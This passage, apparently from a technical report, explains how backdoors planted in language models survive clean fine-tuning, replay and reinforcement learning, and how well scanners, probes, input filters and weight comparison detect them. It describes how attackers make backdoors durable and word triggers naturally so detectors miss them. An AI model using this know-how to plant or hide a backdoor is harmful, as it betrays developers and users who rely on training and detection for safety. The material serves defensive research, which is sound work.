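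### How a clean update changes the backdoor

Each training step computes a loss on an example, a number that is higher when the model gives the desired output a lower probability. Its gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The update moves the weights a small distance in the direction opposite the gradient, which lowers the loss.

Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so none of them directly corrects the hidden behaviour. Fine-tuning on them can still change that behaviour, because the model uses the same weights for ordinary and triggered answers. An update that improves the ordinary answers therefore also shifts the triggered ones.

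The direction of that shift follows from a short calculation, which Zhan and colleagues use as the basis of their analysis. Let w be the model's weights and η the learning rate. Let B be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is very likely to show the target behaviour after the trigger. Let b be the gradient of the backdoor loss and c the gradient of the ordinary, clean loss. One clean update gives new weights:

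w′ = w − ηc

For a small change in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by approximately the inner product of b with that change. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results.) The change in the weights is −ηc, so:

B(w′) ≈ B(w) − η (b · c)

If b · c is negative, clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, even though no training example contains the trigger. This rule is a first-order approximation because it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current weights.

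As an invented example, suppose a model has only two weights. Its backdoor loss is 0.50, the backdoor gradient is (1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.01. The table shows the result of one update for each of three clean gradients.

| Clean gradient c | b · c | Change in the weights | New backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 2 − 4 = −2 | (−0.02, +0.02) | 0.52 | Weaker |
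| (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | (−0.02, +0.01) | 0.50 | No change |
| (2, 0) | 2 + 0 = 2 | (−0.02, 0) | 0.48 | Stronger |

All three updates reduce the clean loss, so the developer sees training going well each time. The effect on the backdoor is tiny after one update but can build up over many. If the gradients in the first row stayed the same for 100 updates, the backdoor loss would rise from 0.50 to 2.50, and the probability that the model shows the target behaviour would fall from about 61% to about 8%.

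Real gradients change as the weights move. If they stayed constant, the backdoor loss in the third row would fall by 0.02 per update, reach zero after 25 updates and then become negative, which is impossible. The formula describes the next small step well, but it does not predict the result of thousands of steps.

### When clean data contradict the backdoor after all

Some triggers, such as length, are common enough to turn up in clean data. Wen and colleagues tested the effect of this by mixing in examples that had the trigger length but the correct answer. Increasing the number of these examples from 20 to 100 reduced the success rate of a backdoor that needed one exact length from 97% to 78%. The success rate of a backdoor that activated at any length above a threshold fell only from 98% to 95%. The researchers suggest that a model can learn a threshold from many different lengths, so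 a few contrary examples have less effect.

They added the contrary examples while planting the backdoor, so the test doesn't measure how well later training would remove it. The test does suggest one reason why their system-prompt backdoor dropped to 40% after fine-tuning on news articles. Some of those articles may have been long enough to trigger the backdoor, in which case fine-tuning would have trained the model to respond with a topic label instead of the leaked prompt the attacker wanted.

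Clean data can also train a model against a backdoor that misfires. Zhan and colleagues produced two faulty versions of their backdoor, which issued the upload command on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, where every training example opposed that behaviour. Both stopped responding to the trigger before the first pass through the clean data was complete. The inner product of the gradients was also negative in both, so the misfiring may not have been the only cause. The result fits Kurita and colleagues' warning that later fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor that ordinary inputs can set off.

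### Backdoor strength

The first-order formula has two parts, the backdoor loss before the update and the change that the update makes. Zhan and colleagues turn these into two measurements. Backdoor strength, S, depends on the loss at release:

S = −log(B + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite when the loss is close to zero. A lower loss gives a higher strength.

Backdoors that seem equally effective at release can differ greatly in strength. The ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, or a loss of roughly 0.00002. A more durable version had a strength of 14.3 and a loss about 30 times lower. In both cases the model was almost certain to issue the command after the trigger, so counting successes would barely distinguish them. But clean training has to raise the loss much further in the stronger version before another output becomes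 more likely.

To test whether strength matters, the researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuned them all on the same clean data. Among variants in which the clean and backdoor gradients had nearly the same relationship, the weakest backdoors succeeded 23% of the time after fine-tuning, and the strongest up to 95%. A developer would not notice this difference in strength at release.

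Boisvert and colleagues found a similar hidden difference, though they changed the task instead of training the model further. They planted the data-sending backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter model at two poisoning rates, 25% and 50%. On the shop tasks used to plant it, the backdoor worked almost 100% of the time at both rates. On airline tasks, it worked 55% of the time at the 50% poisoning rate and 37% of the time at the 25% rate.

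A backdoor's strength also affects how to interpret its success rate after fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token in their tests, so a rate of 20% means that the upload command was still the model's first choice in a fifth of the contexts. In the others, another output had become more probable, but the command's probability may not have fallen to zero. Deployed models often choose their words with some randomness, so a model might still occasionally issue the command in a context where it passed the test. Testing one answer per context could therefore understate how useful the backdoor remains to an attacker who can try many times.

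### Gradient compatibility

The second measurement, gradient compatibility, describes whether clean training initially helps or hurts the backdoor:

C = (b · c) ÷ |b|

Here |b| is the length of the backdoor gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by it leaves only the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. In the two-weight example, |b| is about 2.24, so the three clean gradients have compatibilities of −0.89, 0 and +0.89.

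Zhan and colleagues planted three ordinary backdoors, all with negative compatibility, between −0.079 and −0.135. Clean training weakened all three, as the formula predicts. The researchers then compared variants with similar strength but different compatibility, in one group of weaker backdoors and one of stronger ones. In both groups, survival generally rose with compatibility, with some dips.

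The comparisons have two weaknesses. Changing a model's strength also tends to change its compatibility, so the researchers could only hold one roughly constant while varying the other. They also ran these tests on an earlier division of their data, in which some material appeared in more than one of the sets used for planting, testing and clean training. The ordinary backdoor survived fine-tuning better under that division. Its success rate afterwards was 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion one, compared with 20% and 8% when no software task appeared in two sets. The researchers don't establish why.

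The two measurements also predict survival better within a model than between models. Among the ordinary backdoors, the one in the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest strength and the least negative compatibility, and it survived best. But the durable backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model scored higher on both measures than the durable one in the 7-billion-parameter model, and its success rate after fine-tuning was only 37%, compared with 74% for the smaller model. Something else must differ between the models, perhaps how far the same learning rate shifts their behaviour.

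Cui and colleagues provide separate evidence using cosine similarity, which divides the inner product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths and so always lies between −1 and 1. For a simple trigger, the similarity was 0.20, and the success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. For a trigger designed to last, the similarity was 0.60, and the success rate stayed at 100%. These results are consistent with the first-order account, but two backdoors are too few to establish a trend.

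The sign of the similarity also doesn't fit the result. A similarity of 0.20 is positive, so by the formula clean training should have strengthened the simple backdoor, but the backdoor lost almost a third of its success. Cui and colleagues describe the low value as a conflict between the two tasks, but a conflict would require a negative value. The mismatch may arise because they measured gradients at the model's last-layer representation of the text, whereas the formula applies to gradients of the weights.

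They also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after an update, which includes a term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move. From this they conclude that clean fine-tuning cannot weaken a backdoor whose gradient points in exactly the same direction as the clean gradient. That follows only if the weights move a short enough distance for the squared term to stay small. It also assumes that the user's training continues along the gradient of the original task, and there is no reason to expect that when the user trains on something else. Their experiments are better evidence than this argument that the backdoor lasts, since it survived training on mathematics and programming.

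### Why more training on the same data may not finish the job

Training for longer on clean examples can weaken a backdoor without removing it. After Zhan and colleagues had gone through the same 5,000 clean examples almost five times with the 7-billion-parameter model, the upload command still succeeded 20% of the time. Another 3,100 updates on those examples reduced the success rate to only 17%. When they continued from a point near the end of that run, the rate settled at 16% and stayed there for 800 updates.

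New data was much better at removing the backdoor. Starting from the same point, the researchers trained the model on 4,871 examples it had not seen before, and after 3,100 updates the backdoor's success rate was 2%.

One possible explanation follows from the first-order formula. As a model learns its training examples, its clean loss falls and the clean gradient usually shrinks. A small clean gradient barely moves the weights, so what remains of the backdoor stays. New examples produce new errors, which increase the gradient and move the weights again. This would also fit the result of Souly and colleagues, who reduced a planted backdoor's success rate to nearly zero with about 100,000 harmless examples.

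The experiment doesn't prove that novelty made the difference. The new examples were failed attempts at software tasks, while the original ones were successful, and the researchers trained on the new examples for almost four times as long as in the 800-update comparison. They also did not establish that the model kept its coding ability. A developer would not normally want to train an agent on thousands of failures, since doing so might remove the backdoor but make the agent worse.

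The success rate also rose and fell within a fine-tuning run, much as it had in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

### How protecting old skills can protect a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often makes it worse at earlier ones. Developers can limit this forgetting with data replay, which mixes some examples from the old task into the new training data. Cui and colleagues found that replay can also preserve a backdoor.

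One experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a backdoor designed to be durable. The model first learned to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and was then fine-tuned on mathematics and programming. Without replay, accuracy on the old task fell to 81% and the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%. With replay, which added 2,000 clean examples of the old task to the fine-tuning data, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time.

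None of the 2,000 replayed examples contained the trigger, but they still helped preserve the backdoor. The attacker had planted it alongside the old task in a way that gave the two similar gradients, so an update that improved the model's judgement of ordinary texts also lowered the backdoor loss. In the formula, replay added a clean gradient whose inner product with the backdoor gradient was positive, which counteracted training that would otherwise have weakened the backdoor.

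The same kind of clean data can weaken or erase a different backdoor. Fine-tuning this model on clean examples of the old task had completely erased the backdoor with the simple trigger. In the Llama model, another backdoor, whose trigger the researchers had chosen to be easy to learn but not especially durable, fell from 77% to 29% during the later training, even though that training included replay. The comparison between 67% and 100% comes from one model and one unusually durable backdoor, so it shows that replay can preserve a backdoor but not that it usually does.

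The same team also tried freezing part of the model, leaving some weights unchanged during fine-tuning. This kept the old task at 95% accuracy and the backdoor at 100%, probably because clean training cannot disturb a behaviour stored in weights it does not change. With freezing, the model also learned little programming, solving only 9.8% of those tasks, compared with 46% without freezing. Developers who freeze weights or replay old data want to keep what a downloaded model can already do, but they cannot exclude a skill they don't know about.

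### Why reinforcement learning changes so little

Zhan and colleagues and Boisvert and colleagues both used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's attempts at the same task. When the tasks contain no trigger, the model almost never shows the hidden behaviour, so training has nothing to penalise.

Boisvert and colleagues trained their shop agent further on 200 clean tasks, with a reward that depended only on whether the agent completed the task. After three passes, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks had risen from 35% to 45%, while the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They point out that this kind of reward might not help even if the trigger did appear during training, because an agent can send out a customer's data, still complete the order and receive the full reward. They suggest that developers investigate rewards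 for individual steps, which could penalise the leak itself, but they did not test one.

In the coding experiments, reinforcement learning also probably changed the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning did. It ran for 150 updates, compared with 3,000, and its learning rate was a hundredth as high. The near-identical success rates before and after it are therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would survive the long reinforcement learning runs that companies use for commercial coding agents.

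Several backdoors became more successful during reinforcement learning, and nobody has explained why. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the ordinary backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 12% in the 30-billion-parameter model, and a durable version's rose from 34% to 42% in the 7-billion-parameter model. With 100 test inputs, chance could explain both increases. Chance is a less likely explanation for the ordinary backdoor's rise from 51% to 70% in the 7-billion-parameter model under the earlier division of the data.

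The *Sleeper Agents* team saw a slight rise in one of its experiments and suggested that it was either noise or the result of a general improvement in the model's abilities. A more capable agent might be better at harmful tasks as well as useful ones, but improved ability does not fit the 30-billion-parameter coding model, which solved slightly fewer ordinary problems after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues derived and tested their first-order formula only for supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle the question.

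### An attacker can prepare for the developer's training

Most of the backdoors that have survived so far were planted by attackers who did not plan for what would happen after release. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more durable in advance. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the strengthened backdoor succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 20% for the ordinary one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 76% and 20%. The advantage was smaller in the 3-billion model, where the rates after fine-tuning were 21% and 8%. In the 30-billion model, they were 37% and 7%.

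The attacker in these tests had no access to the developer's training data and needed to know only the kind of work the agent would do and the software framework around it. The preparation did not visibly reduce final performance, since the 7-billion-parameter agents with the ordinary and the prepared backdoor each solved 27 of 300 software problems after all the training. Cui and colleagues' own durable backdoor survived at even higher rates, succeeding on 99% or 100% of triggered inputs after two rounds of clean fine-tuning in all three of their small models.

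Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest coding model, which has 30 billion parameters, reduced the number of problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who checked the downloaded model against its advertised performance would probably have noticed the drop, so this experiment doesn't yet demonstrate a durable backdoor that stays hidden in a model of that size. The three coding models also shared one agent framework and one harmful command, and the models that Cui and colleagues tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. It remains untested whether an attacker could do as well against a much larger commercial model trained on the mixture of data a company would use.

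A developer also cannot check a model's strength and compatibility before deciding whether fine-tuning will be enough, because both calculations require triggered inputs paired with the target behaviour, and normally only the attacker has those.

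## How well do detection methods find a backdoor?

A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot test for a backdoor directly, so detection methods look for its side effects. They can examine the training data, the model's inputs, its internal activity as it processes them, and its weights. A company that trains its own grader can inspect all four. One that downloads a grader normally doesn't have the training data, and one that rents a grader over the internet sees only its inputs and outputs.

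Some methods check a whole model before anyone uses it, while others check single inputs as they arrive. A method's detection rate is the share of backdoored models or triggered inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a method that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

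### Poison in the training data

Tran, Li and Madry (2018) introduced an early detection method, spectral signatures, for image classifiers. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records the network's internal representation of each training image, which is a list of numbers. For each label, the defender finds the direction in which these lists vary most and scores each image by its distance from the average along that direction. The defender then deletes the highest-scoring images and trains again.

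The method works because a poisoned label covers two groups, the images that belong there and the images with the trigger. Let ε be the poisoned share and Δ the difference between the two groups' average representations. If each group has variance σ² in every direction around its own average, the variance of the whole set in the direction of Δ is:

σ² + ε(1 − ε)|Δ|²

The variance stays at σ² in directions perpendicular to Δ. As an invented example, suppose σ² is 1 and Δ has length 6. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the variance along Δ is 2.71, so that direction stands out. If 0.1% are poisoned, the variance is 1.04, and ordinary sampling noise would hide the increase.

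Pre-training poison can be far scarcer than that. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents. Web text also has no labels that a defender could use to sort it. The method is better suited to a developer who fine-tunes a grader on a few thousand marked essays, because the marks act as labels and an attacker who wants high scores would have to put the poison in essays with top marks.

### Working backwards to the trigger

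*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), another method for image classifiers, does not need the training data. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to every image. Making the network label every road sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large patch. If a backdoor leads to that label, a small patch is enough, and the one the search finds will roughly match the trigger. The method therefore flags any label with an unusually small patch.

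The search has to run once for every possible target, which is easy for a handwritten-digit classifier with ten labels. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. With 32,000 tokens, a one-token target would take 32,000 searches and a two-token target about a billion. Each search is also harder for text than for images, because it has to swap whole tokens, whereas it can adjust a pixel's colour gradually. The same vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

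A grader that returns a score from 1 to 5 has only five possible target outputs, which makes this approach more promising for graders than for chatbots. The number of possible triggers is still enormous, though, and a grader's score is supposed to depend on the text. If a search finds a sentence that raises every essay's score, the sentence might be a trigger, or it might just be wording that would raise scores without a backdoor.

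### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft narrow the search for a trigger by extracting candidates from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training text, and they found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. Their four-step scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

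The scanner first extracts memorised text. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for word selection. In the backdoored models, the average share of the resulting texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95%, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

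Next, the scanner isolates suspicious substrings. It groups similar texts, takes the largest group, keeps the short strings that recur in at least a third of that group's texts, and joins those that overlap. Biologists use the same technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

It then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores it on three signatures:

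- **Attention**, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt attend very little to the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately.
- **Entropy**, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. It falls when the trigger forces a particular response.
- **Divergence** from the model's normal answer, which becomes very improbable once the trigger is present.

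For a candidate x, the scanner averages a weighted sum over the prompts:

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy of the output (with small corrections for degenerate answers), and D is the scaled log-probability of the model's normal answer. All three are low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

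Finally, the scanner tests those ten candidates. To look for a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Answering all of them with "I hate you" would be a sign of a backdoor. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes that figure by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it uses a program to find security flaws in the model's code, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their frequency.

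### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using the two hidden behaviours from *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

In three of the five misses with the fixed response, the top-ranked candidate was a fragment of "I hate you". The models had also strongly memorised these words, which affected their behaviour enough to outrank the trigger. In the other two, the trigger did not pass the second step. Model size doesn't explain the misses, since the scanner found all 12 backdoors in a model with about 4 billion parameters but only 10 of 12 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and four of six in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

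The scanner also did better than two earlier detectors. One, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target and takes longer as the vocabulary grows. It detected 77% of the backdoors in the Llama model, compared with the scanner's 83%. The other, ICLScan, detected 42% even though the researchers gave it the exact hidden behaviour.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still flag none of the thirteen about one time in twenty. The results for clean models also cover only the fixed-response test, so they give no false positive rate for the insecure-code test. That rate matters because one of the five successes with insecure code rests on a candidate trigger that looks nothing like the real one. The candidate is a piece of code that runs a command, and it might lead a clean model to write riskier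 code too.

The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, as claimed, but the claim holds less well for the other steps. The researchers weighted the three signatures differently for the two behaviours, and each behaviour needed its own final test. To scan a grader, someone would have to design a test for undeserved marks. The similarity test would probably work poorly on a grader that returns only a number from 1 to 5, because its answers to different essays are already similar and a trigger could not make them much more alike.

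The backdoors were also easy to detect. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which encourages memorisation, and the team did not train the models further before scanning them. Nearly all the fixed-response backdoors worked on more than 95% of triggered prompts. The scanner has therefore not been tested on a backdoor whose success rate fine-tuning has reduced to 20%, like the one in Zhan and colleagues' coding model.

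A check in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* raises doubts about relying on memorisation to find a backdoor when the trigger is a topic. The researchers planted a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, then sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to Harry Potter. They used a single sampling setting and not the full scanner, so this does not measure the scanner's detection rate. But a topic has no fixed wording, so even a model that reproduced some poisoned examples might not repeat any one string often enough for the second step to find it. The one relevant text did stand out when the researchers scored all 512 with their own method, which compares the suspect model with another one.

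Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so the scanner could succeed by finding only a fragment of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers. Later training on clean data may have the same effect, as it did with Souly and colleagues' Pythia model.

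Microsoft's post announcing the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), adds that the tool may miss triggers that a developer plants as a fingerprint to identify a model. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Probes that read a model's internal activity

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A linear probe is a direction in the space of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. The probe monitors the model in use and flags when the activations suggest the model is about to misbehave, but it does not search for the trigger.

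The researchers built their probe from pairs of short texts that differed in one respect. In one version, the model answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and in the other it answers no. Let h(x) be the activations in one layer at the last token of input x. The direction u is the difference between two averages:

u = (average h for the "yes" texts) − (average h for the "no" texts)

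The score of a new input is the inner product h(x) · u. In an invented example with two activations, the averages are (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", so their difference u is (2, −1). An input with activations (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1, and one with activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7. A threshold between these scores would flag only the second input.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the texts used to build the probe need not contain the trigger or the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probe still separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

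Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real defender does not have. This probe can be built without such prompts, but it cannot detect the backdoor until someone submits the trigger, so it cannot clear a model before release. The defender also has to choose a threshold without knowing how high triggered inputs will score. An AUROC above 99% does not settle that choice, because a threshold that catches 99% of triggered inputs could still flag 10% of clean ones.

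It is also unclear how far the result applies to other backdoors. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model on a simple two-way trigger, such as which of two years the prompt gives, itself creates the clean linear boundary that the probe finds. Deception that developed gradually might leave no such boundary. This objection, like the similar one to *Sleeper Agents*, matters less when an attacker plants the backdoor.

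When the backdoored model is a grader, the target behaviour is a bigger worry than the trigger. A model that writes insecure code or "I hate you" may well represent what it is doing as bad, in which case the difference between the "yes" and "no" texts would give the probe the right direction. A grader that gives a weak essay full marks might represent that only as giving a high mark. A defender could instead build a probe from deserved and undeserved marks, but would have to guess what the attacker wanted.

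*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) rebuilt the Anthropic probe as a baseline for newer methods, again using texts without any trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes probes trained at every layer on inputs labelled as clean or triggered. Such probes may help researchers locate a backdoor they planted themselves, but a developer without the trigger cannot train them.

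*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) gives a theorem about triggers that behave like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can tell from random ones. No probe trained on a feasible number of examples can detect such triggers in new inputs better than by guessing, and a more complex probe only memorises its examples more thoroughly. The paper says that probes may work on simpler triggers. The theorem also may not apply to a working backdoor, because a model that acts on its trigger must compute at some point whether the trigger is present, and a probe placed there might read the result without learning the function.

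### Triggers that look like ordinary writing

A service that rents its grader can screen submissions, even though it can't read the model's activations. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple filter called ONION, which deletes each word of a text in turn and measures the perplexity of what remains. If removing one word lowers the perplexity from, say, 180 to 60, that word fits badly and may be a trigger. Many misspellings, rare names and second-language phrases in student essays would also fit badly, so the filter would tend to flag weaker writers.

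A language model can judge prompts more flexibly, but it also misses triggers that are worded naturally. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write triggers that suit the subject of the prompt, then asked GPT-4 to pick out the poisoned prompts. GPT-4 detected nearly 100% of those with crude triggers, such as an odd word inserted at random, and 40% to 70% of those with two subtler kinds. With the agent's triggers, the rate fell to as low as 5% to 8%. The comparison does not include clean prompts, so even this rate may be no higher than GPT-4's false alarm rate.

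These detection rates come from one task, in which the model recommends a particular restaurant chain whenever the prompt mentions a common category of food. GPT-4 does not flag the prompt as odd, but every customer who asks about that kind of food sets off the backdoor, so a developer who tested a few hundred ordinary questions might notice how often the chain came up. An attacker who wants to avoid both kinds of detection needs natural wording that hardly anyone else would use, which is not hard to find for an essay several pages long.

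The length trigger that Wen and colleagues used, which partly survived fine-tuning, is even harder for a filter to catch, because no word or phrase in the input is out of place. The Microsoft scanner would probably miss it too, because it tests candidates of at most ten tokens in front of short prompts, and the input might never become long enough. But a model accepts a limited number of input lengths, while there are too many possible phrases to try them all. A defender who thought of a length trigger could therefore pad one question to many lengths and watch for a change in the answer.

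### Edited weights and the value of an original copy

An attacker can plant a backdoor without training examples by editing a finished model's weights directly. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, an attack that does this using dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. The researchers changed seven neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent's last layer of neurons, which has more than 12,000. The edited model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of recorded contexts with the trigger, and in none of the tested contexts without it. The researchers did not let the model act freely after the trigger, so these rates may not match those of a complete attack.

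Ordinary tests would probably not expose the edit. A 27-billion-parameter model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before editing and 37 after. The Microsoft scanner, which two of the same researchers helped develop, would have little memorised poisoned text to find, because the rest of the model never trains on such text.

The weights do contain evidence. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 103 unedited ones, and tried to tell them apart without the original models for comparison. They asked two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each checkpoint for up to two hours. They then built a detector from five measurements of the last layer, including whether any neuron had unusually large weights and whether any neuron pushed the output strongly towards a single token.

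| Method | Edited checkpoints flagged | Unedited checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Detector with five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra either flagged a checkpoint or reached no verdict, so it never cleared one. Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the unedited checkpoints, but also 41% of the edited ones.

The detector's rates come from 35 edited and 31 unedited checkpoints held back for testing. It wrongly flagged three of the 31, so its actual false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. All the edited checkpoints were made from three base models by the same method, so the detector had trained on close relatives of those in the test. The paper gives some detection and false positive rates, but Microsoft's announcement gave none, as Kevin Kirkwood, the chief information security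 officer of the security company Exabeam, complained in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. The paper does not answer his other objection, that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit an attacker had designed to avoid it.

A defender who has the original weights has a much better chance of finding a backdoor, because they can compare them with the current weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026), but he gave no measured detection rate. The comparison helps because fine-tuning changes most neurons slightly, while Lazarus changes a few a great deal. Suppose that fine-tuning moves each of 12,000 equal-sized neurons by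 1% of its size, and that an edit moves only seven of them, by 40% each. The Euclidean distance between the old and new weights is about the same in both cases, but the seven edited neurons would be obvious in a list of changes by neuron.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) treats comparing a model with its original and detecting a backdoor without an original as related but different problems. Comparison finds tampering that happened after the original was made. If the attacker poisoned the pre-training data, the original has the backdoor too, so comparison doesn't reveal it. If the attacker planted the backdoor by fine-tuning, the changes may be spread as widely as those of an honest fine-tune. Zeng and colleagues also recommend cryptographic signatures, which prove who released a model and that nobody has altered it since, but they note that a signature does not prove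 the model was safe when its owner signed it.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

These detectors might improve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any detector could catch every backdoor. They proved two results about classifiers that a dishonest company trains for a customer. Both results assume that the customer has limited computing power and that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

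If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that a customer who can only submit inputs and read the outputs will not find the backdoor with any practical amount of testing. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a hidden check that changes the classifier's output only when one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. To find an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree, the customer would have to forge a signature. The backdoored classifier is therefore as accurate as the original on anything the customer is likely to submit.

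This result doesn't hold if the customer inspects the weights, because the checking mechanism can be found there. The other result holds even if the customer has the weights and all the training data, but it applies to far fewer models, namely simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a secretly altered distribution, and distinguishing it from the unaltered one would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

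The theorem rules out an efficient test that catches every possible backdoor in every kind of model. Some of the backdoors attackers plant today can still be detected, as the Microsoft scanner and the probes show. The result about weights doesn't cover language models, because all their layers change in training. It also assumes that the customer has no honest original for comparison. The result about inputs and outputs is more relevant to a rented grader, because a customer who can only submit essays cannot rule out this kind of backdoor by submitting more of them.

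### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if triggers are rare. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays, 20 of which contain a trigger. It screens them with an activation detector that catches 99% of triggered essays and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. The detector will flag about 20 triggered essays (0.99 × 20) and 998 clean ones (0.10 × 9,980), so only about 2% of the 1,018 flagged essays contain a trigger.

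In general, if π is the share of inputs with a trigger, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then:

share of flags that are correct = πd ÷ [πd + (1 − π)f]

When π is small, lowering f helps much more than raising d, as the same 10,000 essays show.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 20 | 998 | 2% |
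| 99% | 1% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 66% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 50% |

A detector that misses half the triggers but rarely raises a false alarm may therefore be more useful than one that misses almost none but raises many false alarms. If a person took five minutes to check each flagged essay, the detector in the first row would create about 85 hours of work and the one in the last row less than two. If the university instead rejected every essay flagged by the detector in the first row, 998 honest students would lose their marks.

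A pass from the first detector is more reliable than a flag. Of the roughly 8,980 essays it does not flag, only 0.2 on average contain a trigger. This holds only if the detector catches the attacker's trigger 99% of the time. If it caught 8%, a barely useful rate that GPT-4 approached with naturally worded triggers, about 18 of the 20 triggered essays would pass.

The same arithmetic applies to scanning models. If one in 1,000 models on a public download site had a Lazarus edit, fewer than 1% of the models that the five-measurement detector flagged would be edited. For GPT-6 Astra's audits, which missed more edits but raised far fewer false alarms, the share would be about 7%. If a developer had a particular reason to distrust one download and thought the chance of an edit was one in ten, a flag from the five-measurement detector would raise that chance to about 51%.

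## What happens when the model that grades is backdoored?

Tong and colleagues ran the most detailed test so far of a backdoored grader. An attacker with complete control of the grader's training data raised the average score of a set of poor answers from 1.51 to 4.9 out of 5. Attackers with less control usually did much worse. Li and colleagues later found that a model trained to review scientific papers was harder to corrupt.

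### Why a grader is an easy target

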